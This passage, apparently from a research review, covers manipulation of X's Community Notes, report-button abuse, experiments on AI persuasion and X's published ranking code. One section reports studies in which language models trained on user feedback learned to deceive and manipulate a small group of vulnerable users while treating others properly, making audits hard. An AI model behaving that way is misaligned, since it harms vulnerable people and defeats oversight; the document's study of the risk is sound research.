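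Truong and colleagues simulated this kind of attack with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. They gave each note a true level of helpfulness and each rater a true viewpoint, and matched the number and mix of ratings to X's data. They then generated ratings, ran X's open-source algorithm on them and compared its decisions with the correct ones.

The algorithm tries to filter out bad raters by excluding anyone whose ratings match its verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. This worked well while bad raters were rare. But when about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note, they changed the verdicts so much that their ratings matched the verdicts. The filter then stopped removing them, and the algorithm published none of the helpful notes.

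A more selective group marked down only helpful notes with a particular slant. When the population wasn't polarised and this group made up about 20% of raters, the algorithm published none of the targeted notes, while other notes were hardly affected. The attack was easier when the population was polarised and when raters tended to choose notes from one side. Depending on these conditions, 5% to 19% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

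The filter was of little use here, since most of the raters it removed were honest and switching it off barely changed the results. It has the same weakness as fake-profile detectors that mostly raise false alarms, and attackers can also shift the standard it applies to raters.

Even without bad raters, the algorithm left roughly two in five helpful notes unpublished under favourable conditions. It missed only 1.3% in a smaller test where every rater judged every note. A shortage of ratings on real notes may therefore explain much of the problem, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

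Real groups have tried to suppress notes. *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes*, in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers. The channel's account on X had made an unfounded claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, and within about three hours contributors' ratings had given a note refuting the claim "helpful" status. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost that status. Researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another had urged followers to rate notes unhelpful.

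The timing suggests that the appeal worked, but notes attract more ratings once they are public, and this one might have lost support anyway. To find out, researchers would have to identify which ratings came from the channel's subscribers and recalculate the score without them.

### How far the two studies agree

The studies by Selvam and Truong seem to disagree about how many people it takes to manipulate Community Notes, but they measured different things.

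| | Selvam and colleagues | Truong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Real notes and ratings from X | Simulated notes and ratings, matched to X's data |
| Main aim of the attack | Publish weak notes | Suppress helpful notes |
| Method | Imitate people with different views | Mark down helpful notes |
| Size of the attack | Fewer than 10 ratings on one note | 5–20% of all raters |
| Measure of quality | The algorithm's own score | True helpfulness, set by the simulation |

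The June 2025 dataset that Truong and colleagues used as their model contained about 1.15 million raters. Five per cent of that is nearly 58,000 accounts, which would cost about $173,000 a month at $3 each. This is far more than the $30.50 for the smaller attack, but the larger one suppresses a whole class of notes rather than changing the status of one.

The gap is smaller when measured in ratings per note. The simulated notes received 92 ratings on average, so when 5–20% of raters were bad, each note received roughly 5 to 18 bad ratings. Selvam and colleagues likewise found that a handful of hostile ratings could take down many published notes. The simulation spread bad raters over notes at random, so a group that concentrates on a few notes, as the Telegram channel did, might need far fewer people.

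It is harder to tell whether Community Notes makes good decisions when nobody attacks it. Truong and colleagues could count errors because they decided in advance which notes were helpful, but their error rates depend on how closely the simulated raters resemble real ones, and they acknowledge that they can't fully capture how real people decide. Selvam and colleagues used real ratings but treated the algorithm's score as the standard, so they couldn't check whether the score itself was wrong.

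### Who benefits from open code and data

X says it publishes the algorithm and its data so that anyone can audit them. The ratings appear after a 48-hour delay. Attackers can also download the data, run the code and estimate the viewpoints of raters and notes. Selvam and colleagues put the cost of preparing the necessary data at no more than $20, and concede that X can't raise that cost much without becoming less transparent.

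The delay makes attacks somewhat harder because attackers can't see a new note's current ratings and must predict how the algorithm will score it. But it also hinders people trying to catch them. Truong and colleagues cite an average of 26 hours from submission to publication for notes that succeed. Outside observers often can't see the ratings behind a note until it has been public for most of a day, and by then many people have already read the post.

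A longer delay would make new ratings less useful to attackers, but they could still estimate viewpoints from old ones. X also forbids outsiders from training models on the text of notes. This rule may deter honest researchers more than manipulators, who are already breaking the rules.

Openness also made both studies possible. Selvam and colleagues needed real ratings to measure how close notes were to the threshold, and Truong and colleagues needed the code to test the filter. The studies show that openness led to at least one new defence, but not whether publication has prevented more manipulation than it has enabled, because neither compares Community Notes with a version whose code and ratings are secret.

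Meta discloses less about the Community Notes system that it runs on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In a request for advice from its Oversight Board, an expert body that reviews its content policies, Meta (2025) says it first built the system on X's open-source algorithm. The system now gives each note a "Helpful Consensus" score based on how many "helpful" ratings it receives and whether they come from people who usually disagree. A note must score above a threshold that Meta doesn't specify.

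Contributors on Meta must rate 10 notes before their ratings count, according to its help page *Community Notes*, last updated in September 2026. People can view published notes, but the page doesn't mention releasing code or ratings. Meta says it is still working out how best to share information about the system. TikTok has a similar programme called Footnotes. According to Truong and colleagues, neither company gives researchers access to its data or algorithm. They write that TikTok adopted the same core algorithm as X, whereas Selvam and colleagues know of publicly disclosed algorithms only for X and Meta.

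This secrecy only partly protects Meta. An attacker can learn the general method from X's code, but would have to guess the threshold and couldn't download other people's ratings. Outside researchers lack the same information, so they can't check whether the attacks on X would work on Meta.

Some of these defences are public. Meta argues that mass voting is less likely to work because people with different views have to agree, but synthetic consensus is designed to get around this requirement. Admitting contributors at random from a waiting list is a better defence. If Meta admitted one applicant in ten, an attacker would need about 100 eligible accounts to get ten in. But honest volunteers would face the same wait, and the system already publishes few notes. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* reports that about 900 notes appeared in the first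 six months of the American programme.

The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* concludes that community notes could improve online discussion if they have enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation. According to The Decoder, the board also warned that AI makes it easier to create and run networks of accounts. In the cost model, AI would save attackers little on ratings, which already cost only a few cents, and they would still have to pay for phone numbers. AI could help them more by making each account's behaviour more varied and believable, so that a coordinated group would be harder to detect.

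### A shared result based on individual profiles

Community Notes doesn't personalise its verdicts, so people see a note that passes the threshold whatever their politics. But the algorithm needs a profile of every rater to reach these verdicts, and attackers exploit the way it builds the profiles.

However, manipulation would be easier without profiles. Under a simple majority vote, the one-sided note with 80% approval would appear even without disguised accounts. With bridging, an attacker has to acquire accounts, build different histories for them and avoid detection. Here a more detailed model of each person makes the system harder to manipulate, although it also creates a new way to attack it.

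The profiles also raise a privacy problem. Anyone who runs X's code on the published ratings can estimate a contributor's viewpoint, which usually reflects political orientation. If that contributor is identified, their politics may be revealed too. Meta withholds its ratings data and doesn't show the names of people who write notes, which protects contributors but prevents outsiders from checking for coordinated voting.

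The method also depends on what people disagree about. Meta told the Oversight Board that in some countries the main divisions may be social or ethnic rather than ideological, which could affect how many notes get published. Adding more dimensions of viewpoint might capture such divisions and make imitation harder. But Selvam and colleagues warn that the algorithm might then treat differences in taste, such as whether people like humour in a note, as if they were political divides. Agreement between people with different tastes could then count as bridging a divide.

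### Abuse of report buttons

Report buttons are meant to protect users by letting them flag possible breaches of the rules, but a group can also report someone's posts just to silence them. Neither of the two studies tested this, and outsiders would find it hard to test without access to confidential reports.

Suppose a platform hides any post that gets 20 reports until a moderator has checked it. A group of 25 people dislikes a journalist named Lena and reports everything she writes. The moderators find nothing wrong and restore every post, but each one is hidden for its first few hours, when most people would have read it.

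Besides the risk of automatic hiding, the group's reports could lead X to rank Lena's posts lower for other people. Predicted reports lower a post's score on X, and the model could learn from the group's reports to predict more of them for her posts.

The platform could give more weight to people whose past reports were justified. Suppose each report's weight is the share of the person's earlier reports that moderators upheld, and a first report counts as 0.2. If moderators have upheld only a tenth of the hostile group's reports, its 25 members together count as 2.5 reports, well below the limit of 20. But 25 first-time reporters of a violent threat would count as only 5, so it would take 100 of them to hide the post. The hostile group could also improve its record by reporting obvious spam for a while, much as a fake rater can build up credit under the Influence Limiter.

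Another option is to treat many similar reports that arrive together as one. This would weaken the attack on Lena, but it would also weaken the complaints of thirty pupils who all report, on the same evening, a video humiliating a classmate. Their reports would look coordinated, perhaps because the pupils agreed to send them.

Platforms can also leave material visible while they check it. Meta does this when the author of a post objects to a note. Different contributors review the note, which stays up unless they agree that it is unhelpful, so an author can't remove an accurate note just by complaining. However, a false note also stays up during the review.

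Meta lets readers like or dislike a published note, but these reactions don't affect whether it stays up. Mass disliking therefore can't remove a note, whether the dislikes come from a hostile group or from readers who have spotted a mistake. Contributors can, however, report a note for breaking Meta's Community Standards, before or after it is published. Meta then judges the note under its content rules, and a bridging vote doesn't protect it from being removed by mistake.

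## Experiments on people and on simulated users

False ratings and hostile reports can change what a recommender shows, but people may ignore what they see. Researchers have to experiment on people to find out how much a recommendation or an argument influences them, and whether it influences them more when the system knows more about them. Much of the recent evidence comes from experiments with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they can cheaply write a different argument for each person.

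### Debates with and without personal data

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 people for ten-minute written debates. Participants argued for or against a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms. Their opponent was either another participant or OpenAI's language model GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and GPT-4 had instructions to use these details to be more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

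The researchers estimated the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side after the debate. The table compares these odds with those in debates between two people without personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

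The 81% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it combines the effects of two differences. Dividing the odds for GPT-4 with data by the odds for GPT-4 without data isolates the effect of the data. The result is 1.812/1.219 = 1.487, or 48.7% higher odds. The article originally reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, changing the P value to 0.07 and giving a 95% interval of −2.9% to +127.6%.

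If half the people who debate GPT-4 when it has no personal data about them end up rating its side 4 or 5, the 48.7% higher odds with personalisation would raise that share to 60%, with an interval from 49% to 69%. The data are therefore consistent with either a large benefit from personalisation or none.

### Personal data compared with other ways to persuade

A much larger study gives a more precise answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data:

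- They added the participant's initial rating, and the reasons he or she had written for it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on conversations that included this information and nine further details, such as age, ideology and party.
- They used a second model, called a reward model, to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies in the light of all these details.

Across the three methods, personal data made the models more persuasive by 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method produced a gain of more than 1 point. An average conversation moved people by 9.4 points compared with a control group, so the gain from personal data was about a twentieth of that, and other changes had larger effects.

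| Change | Gain in points | 95% interval or P value |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Letting a reward model choose the replies of open-source models | 2.32 | P < 0.001 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 | P < 0.001 |

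The instruction to rely on facts requires no knowledge of the person. It also made the models' factual claims less accurate. When the newer of two GPT-4o versions followed it, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models moved attitudes 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1), even though the debaters had prepared for hours and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved attitudes 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did (4.3 to 7.5). In a separate experiment, people gave 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking with a model than after talking with a canvasser (11.3 to 18.1).

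These experiments compared persuaders, not amounts of personal data, but they suggest that the models were more persuasive mainly because they made more claims. When the researchers limited one group of models to human typing speed and to messages about as long as the debaters', the models' factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and their lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared (0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, listening or their partner's values were no more persuasive than those who said they had relied on facts.

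In a follow-up five to ten months later, the models' effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. They also found no lasting effect on donations.

### Why the estimates differ

The figures of 81% and 0.43 points aren't directly comparable, because only the second measures the effect of personal data alone. The fair comparison is with the corrected 48.7% from the debates. Its interval includes zero because each of the two groups had only 150 debates, so the debate study doesn't rule out an effect as small as the one the larger study found.

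There may also be a real difference between the two settings. In the debates, GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at a time, so it could make few arguments and the choice of each one mattered more. A model that makes 25 claims in a conversation may happen to include the argument that suits the listener, even without any information about them. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why making more claims is more persuasive. Researchers could test it by varying message length and access to personal data in the same experiment.

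A model without a profile can still learn about people as they talk. If a woman says she opposes a new railway because it would run past her house, the model can respond to that concern without knowing her age or party. The 0.43 points therefore measure how much a profile adds to a conversation that is already partly personalised.

Few other studies can help answer the question. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed had explicitly used personalisation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on AI persuasion that adapts to people's physiological signals, summarises the evidence as mixed. Messages matched to a person's personality or values can work better than generic ones, but some large studies found that such targeting added little to a strong generic message.

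### From a chat to a feed

Participants in the 2026 experiments on attitudes were paid volunteers, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may look at a post for two seconds. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message. In an earlier version of the debate study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also doubted that results from debates with a fixed structure would carry over to social networks, where discussions are spontaneous.

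In two experiments, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people six appeals from cancer charities, designed to look like posts on X. Participants could divide a bonus of 10 cents between the charities and themselves. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were deliberately written for a different sort of person. Personalised posts did better in the experiment with 642 participants, and posts aimed at the wrong sort of person did worse in the one with 658. A feed that infers people's traits from their behaviour will sometimes get them wrong, so its average gain from personalised messages could be smaller than in an experiment where people state their traits.

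A recommender, however, has far more data than these researchers did, and it can also use them to choose whom to approach, when, and about what. The chat experiments didn't test this. The researchers chose the participants and assigned topics at random, then measured whether a model argued better when it knew whom it was talking to.

Suppose a betting app has 1,000 customers. An offer tempts 20% of the 50 who have trouble controlling their gambling, and about 1% of the other 950. Sending the offer to everyone brings in about 20 bets, half of them from the 50 vulnerable customers. If the app identifies these 50 and sends the same offer only to them, it gets 10 bets from a twentieth of the messages. Researchers who only tested different wordings might conclude that personal data made no difference.

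### Displayed predictions change ratings

Some recommenders show users a personal prediction, such as "we think you'll give this film four stars". According to *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a paper on the film site MovieLens, experiments by Cosley and colleagues (2003) and Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) found that seeing such a prediction shifts people's ratings towards it.

If so, honest customers can unintentionally reinforce a manipulation. Suppose a shop displays a product's average rating, honest customers think it deserves 2 stars, and a tenth of the ratings are fakes that give it 5. If the display had no influence, the average would be 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3. Now suppose each honest customer's rating moves a share *a* of the way from their real opinion towards the displayed average *d*. The average then settles where

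d = 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (2 + a(d − 2))

| Share *a* (invented) | Displayed average | Error caused by the fakes | Error left in the honest ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.39 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 2.55 | 0.55 | 0.27 |

Deleting the fake accounts would not fully repair the damage, because honest customers gave their ratings while the displayed rating was too high. The shop would also have to discount those customers' ratings, or collect new ones without showing people a rating first.

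The influence of a displayed prediction on users' ratings also makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. If it predicts 4 stars for a film that a viewer would otherwise have rated 3, and she gives it 3.5 after seeing the prediction, the measured error is half a star instead of a whole one. A personal prediction is harder to question than a public average because she can't compare it with what other people see. But these findings are about the influence of a displayed number, so we can't tell from them whether that influence is stronger when the system knows more about the person.

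### Systems that learn from simulated users

A recommender can also influence people because its training rewards it for doing so, even if nobody intended it to. Researchers have studied this risk with simulated users, which are programs that respond to content according to rules the researchers choose.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares recommenders trained with and without a penalty for changing what users prefer. An invented example shows why a recommender might change preferences in the first place. Mia's feed shows her one video a day. She opens gardening videos 30% of the time and videos of public quarrels 20% of the time, but each quarrel she is offered makes her five percentage points more likely to open the next one. A recommender that considers only today's video always picks gardening, and gets an average of 3 clicks in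 ten days. One that plans ahead picks quarrels every day and gets

0.20 + 0.25 + 0.30 + … + 0.65 = 4.25 clicks

The extra clicks come from changing what Mia likes. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.03 clicks for every percentage point a preference shifts. By the tenth day, Mia's interest in quarrels has risen by 45 points, so the penalty is 1.35 and quarrels score 2.90, which puts gardening ahead again. But the same penalty could stop the recommender from introducing Mia to jazz, which she might be glad to discover, so the designer has to decide which changes in taste are unwelcome.

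*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes experiments in which language models chatted with simulated users. The models were trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, in this case user feedback such as a thumbs-up. They reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded such behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else properly.

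This makes the behaviour hard to find. If 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, an auditor who reads 20 random conversations has a 67% chance of seeing none of them. With 100 conversations, the chance is still 13%. An auditor would do better to look for vulnerable users first, but that requires sensitive information about them.

Both papers show what can happen, but neither measures how often it happens on real platforms. The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, so the 2% is an assumption, not an estimate of how many real people are vulnerable. Real people might notice the manipulation and leave, or they might be easier to manipulate than the simulated users.

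In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change participants' minds. Using it made open-source models more persuasive but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. This is some evidence from real people that rewarding influence can have unintended side effects. Giving the reward model personal data, however, increased persuasion by less than 1 point.

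That small average doesn't rule out the kind of targeting Williams and Carroll describe. If personal data made no difference for 98% of people and moved the other 2% by 21.5 points, the average gain would still be 0.43. To distinguish a small effect on everyone from a large effect on a few, researchers would have to identify in advance the people likely to be vulnerable and measure the effect on them separately.

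### Users who adapt to the algorithm

People can also change their behaviour to influence the recommender. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes an experiment with a custom-built music player. Participants received different information about how its algorithm worked, and different incentives to care about what it would play later. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they already behaved strategically on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked so that the platform would not show them too much of the same. The paper concludes that such behaviour is common, although taking part in the experiment may have made participants more likely to remember doing it.

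Suppose Omar enjoys a sea shanty but doesn't want the app to recommend them all week, so he doesn't press "like". This works if the app learns from likes, but if it learns mainly from listening time, he has to skip the song halfway through instead. Telling users which signals count gives them more control over their own feeds. Omar isn't cheating anyone by using that information, unlike a seller who pads her product descriptions.

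Under collaborative filtering, Omar's silence can also affect what other people hear. If 40 of every 100 people who enjoy the shanty would normally press "like", and half of those 40 now hold back, the song looks half as popular. A platform that discloses its signals might therefore change what they mean. It could avoid some of this by adding a button for "I like this, but don't show me more", so people like Omar would not have to hide their tastes.

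### Explanations, labels and trust

Explanations could help people notice when a recommender is steering them, or they could make its recommendations more convincing. *Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013) offers a way to distinguish these effects, using explanations that mention other people, such as "your friend Priya likes this". Participants rated how much they expected to like an item, then rated it again after trying it. An explanation is persuasive if it raises the first rating, and informative if it brings the first rating closer to the second.

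For example, suppose Leo expects to rate a song 5 out of 10, and would rate it 4 after hearing it. If an explanation that names Priya raises his expectation to 8, it is persuasive, but his error grows from 1 point to 4. An explanation that lowered his expectation to 4 would be informative, but a platform that wants people to play the song would have little reason to show it.

Most people's expectations depended mainly on how much they already thought they would like the item, and the explanation had a secondary influence. Users' comments indicated that naming a trusted friend could make a recommendation more credible, while naming a friend whose taste they didn't know or share made them less keen. A platform could exploit this without lying. If six of Leo's friends like the song, it can name the one he trusts most.

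More trust doesn't always change what people do. *Sensed but Not Told* mentions experiments in which chatbots asked for charitable donations. Changing the chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy, but did not consistently affect donations. Researchers who only ask people how much they trust a recommender may therefore miss its influence, or see influence where there is none.

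People are also poor at noticing when someone misleads them. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Users might find an explanation full of plausible facts just as hard to check.

A plain label is simpler to understand. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested such a label with 2,012 people who often read e-books, each of whom chose a book to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others used a chatbot, which in some groups tried to persuade them to choose sponsored books.

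The researchers measured how well people noticed the promotion by asking them which books the system had favoured. The last column of the table gives the average share of correct answers, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | 95% interval | Correctly identified promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 18.3–26.5% | 2.9% |
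| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 22.5–31.2% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% | 56.4–65.9% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 50.6–60.4% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that promoted them subtly | 40.7% | 35.9–45.5% | 9.5% |

Listing sponsored books first had little effect, but active persuasion had a large one. The warning and labels roughly doubled the detection score, but more than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book, a fall of 5.7 percentage points that was not statistically significant. A rough interval calculated from the standard errors runs from a fall of 12.5 points to a rise of 1.1, so labels may help somewhat, but they fell far short of undoing the chatbot's influence. Hiding the promotion roughly halved the chatbot's advantage over the search page.

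Participants could swap their book for $1, and about a third kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. In each group that had faced active persuasion, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels from the start, so some of them may not have understood the labels until the researchers told them what they meant.

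## What deployed feeds show: published code and field studies

Researchers controlled the recommender in the experiments on people, but on a live platform the company does, and outsiders usually have to infer the ranking rule from what appears in their feeds. X is a partial exception because it has published parts of its recommendation code several times since 2023. In early 2026 it was the only major social network to have done so, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

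### What X published, and when

Twitter first released code for its recommendation algorithm on 31 March 2023. The engagement weights counted a like as 0.5 retweets, a reply as 27 and a reply that the post's author answered as 75, according to CSMaP, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics.

The January 2026 code describes a different system, which uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. The transformer uses the record of what a user has liked, replied to and shared to estimate how likely that user is to take each of 15 actions on a new post. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Hand-engineered features are quantities that engineers have chosen for the model to consider, such as how often a user replies to a certain author.

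X's 2023 formula, like the new one, combined predicted probabilities, as the notes that CSMaP quotes show. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget instead that the 2023 system scored posts by their actual likes and replies, while the new one scores them by predictions. The larger change is in how X makes the predictions. The software still uses some hand-written rules, which remove old posts and posts with muted keywords, lower the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, and adjust the scores of posts from strangers.

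| Release | What X published | What X withheld |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Ranking code, engagement weights | Trained models, training data |
| January 2026 | Code for the transformer-based system | Weights, trained model, training data |
| May 2026 | A small trained model, code for spam detection and ad placement | Weights, the live model, training data |
| August 2026 | A much larger codebase, including weights | The live model, training data, systems that predict rule-breaking |

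On 10 January 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish the code within seven days and to repeat this every four weeks with notes for developers, PPC Land reports. X released the code on 20 January. The next major update came about 16 weeks later, on 15 May, by which time Musk's schedule would have produced four. Another major release followed on 13 August, about 13 weeks after that.

X had been slow to update its published code before. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, the company never updated the 2023 code, but Narayanan noted in his Knight First Amendment Institute commentary that the file of weights changed once, soon after its release.

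Updates seem to have become more frequent since August. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick lists five successive values of one weight between August and early December. He is an X user who reads the releases with the help of an AI model, and nobody appears to have checked his readings independently.

Musk also promised in July to publish the whole codebase and to invite outsiders to check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The August release left out the systems that use X's language model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, so that spammers could not learn to evade them, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X let outside specialists review the code before publication, but a code review can't confirm that the same code runs on the company's servers.

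### Can outsiders explain the feed?

X argues that openness lets people see how the feed works and watch engineers improve it. When Musk published the January code, he conceded that the algorithm was "dumb" but said users could at least see X struggle to make it better. In August X added a page called Under the Hood, where a randomly chosen group of users can check whether labels on their accounts or posts limit their reach. The published code shows what these labels do.

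Researchers objected that the January release was not enough for an audit. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the code was "redacted" and gave only a pretence of transparency. Lazzaroni wanted to simulate the feed but lacked the trained model. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, because a model trained on biased data may be biased however well its code is written. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, the code shows the architecture but not whether X systematically favours certain political content.

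Suppose a post about immigration appears at the top of Tom's feed. A researcher with the code and the weights could tell that the post probably ranked first because the model predicted an unusually high chance that Tom would reply. Finding out why the model predicted this, or whether it does so for most posts about immigration, would also require the live model and the records of many users.

The small model X added in May lets outsiders run the whole process on their own computers, but it may rank posts quite differently from the large model X uses.

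Fragments of code can also mislead. In 2023 readers found labels such as "author_is_elon" and "author_is_democrat" in Twitter's code and suspected favouritism. Anil Dash, chief executive of the software company Glitch, told Fortune (2023) that the explanation was probably boring. He considered the release a political declaration and likened its incompleteness to that of misinformation.

The August release answered part of the researchers' objection, and an exchange that month shows how much outsiders can now learn. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes a *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* study of 715 American X users. Participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 values, such as tolerance and dominance, and a browser extension then collected posts from their algorithmic feed and their feed of followed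 accounts. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a participant's stated values, particularly for Democrats. One of the researchers, Ziv Epstein, pointed to the heavy weight the algorithm gives replies, which made up less than 7% of interactions. People who reply to a post that angers them may get more posts like it.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, answered that this was no longer true. He agreed that predicted replies had been the largest cause, but said that X had since given them a "15x boost" on posts by friends and that provocative content had fallen sharply. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other. That makes the weight four times as large, not fifteen. Outsiders can therefore correct Bier's description of the change from the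 code, but they would need data from many feeds to check its effect.

### Advice to creators, and evidence of gaming

Advice on how to exploit the code appeared as soon as X published it, including a PiunikaWeb (2026) article on the day of the January release. Engadget reports that one post telling users X would reward people who "conversate" got more than 350,000 views, while others recommended videos or sticking to a single subject. Thickstun said that nobody could draw such conclusions from the code. X had removed the weights from the January release "for security reasons".

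By August creators had the actual weights, but they often misread them. On the day of the release, Malk wrote in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that sharing a link is worth 40 times as much as a like and that a single report can destroy a post. The weights were 0.5 for a like, 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for a report, so many people concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

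But the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past reports. If a viewer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting a post, the post loses 0.0234 points for that viewer, about as many as a 5% chance of a like would add. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight to make any difference. (Actual reports can still hurt a post indirectly, as in the example of the journalist Lena.)

Mick's list also shows that comparing a single weight over time can mislead. The weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, which he describes as a larger penalty. The weight on a like rose proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from about 86 times the weight on a like to about 79 times.

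None of this advice is evidence that creators gamed the feed successfully. To measure gaming, researchers would have to show that creators changed their posts after a disclosure, that the changed posts reached more people, and that readers found them no better. No one appears to have done this for either the 2023 or the 2026 release. Narayanan wrote soon after the first release that it was too early to tell whether the code would make gaming easier, and later commentators have offered many tips without testing them.

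Indirect evidence suggests that X expects gaming or has seen it. The code contains a spam check for "copy link bait", posts that ask people to copy their link, which is one of the most highly rewarded actions. Mick reports that on 19 November X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. By early December the software was checking these labels on the top 200 candidates for each feed. A post labelled as fishing for replies would get no credit for predicted replies. Mick couldn't confirm that this penalty was active, because one last switch isn't in the public code.

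If X introduced the labels because creators had read the August weights, then publishing the weights did encourage gaming, and X responded in the way Narayanan said platforms could. But people begged for replies and shares long before any platform published its weights. Without a count of such posts before and after 13 August, we can't tell from the labels whether the disclosure encouraged gaming.

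### Anti-gaming rules that are public

X publishes some of the rules it uses against gaming. The January code gave credit for a predicted video view only if the video exceeded a minimum length. This stops creators from collecting easy credit with clips that end before anyone can scroll away. X left out the minimum length, but it was apparently known by November. Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update* advises creators that a video must run for more than 10 seconds to enter X's video lists.

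A creator with an eight-second clip can now hold the last frame for three more seconds with little effort, which doesn't benefit viewers. As in Hardt and colleagues' model, a higher threshold would exclude the padded clips, but it would also exclude good videos of 11 or 12 seconds whose makers don't want to pad them.

X's rule against "fast reply spam" covers replies posted so quickly that the person replying can hardly have read the post. X keeps these replies out of the algorithmic feed for 30 days and does not notify the person they answer. It does not publish the cut-off. If the limit were 20 seconds and spammers knew it, they would set their software to wait 21. They could still find the limit by testing different delays from several accounts. The Under the Hood page would make this easier if it lists the rule's label, although only some accounts at least a year old have access to the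 page. The rule exempts accounts that X trusts or that have many followers, so its mistakes mostly affect newcomers.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

Code can't show how a feed affects its users, so researchers have randomly assigned people to an algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first.

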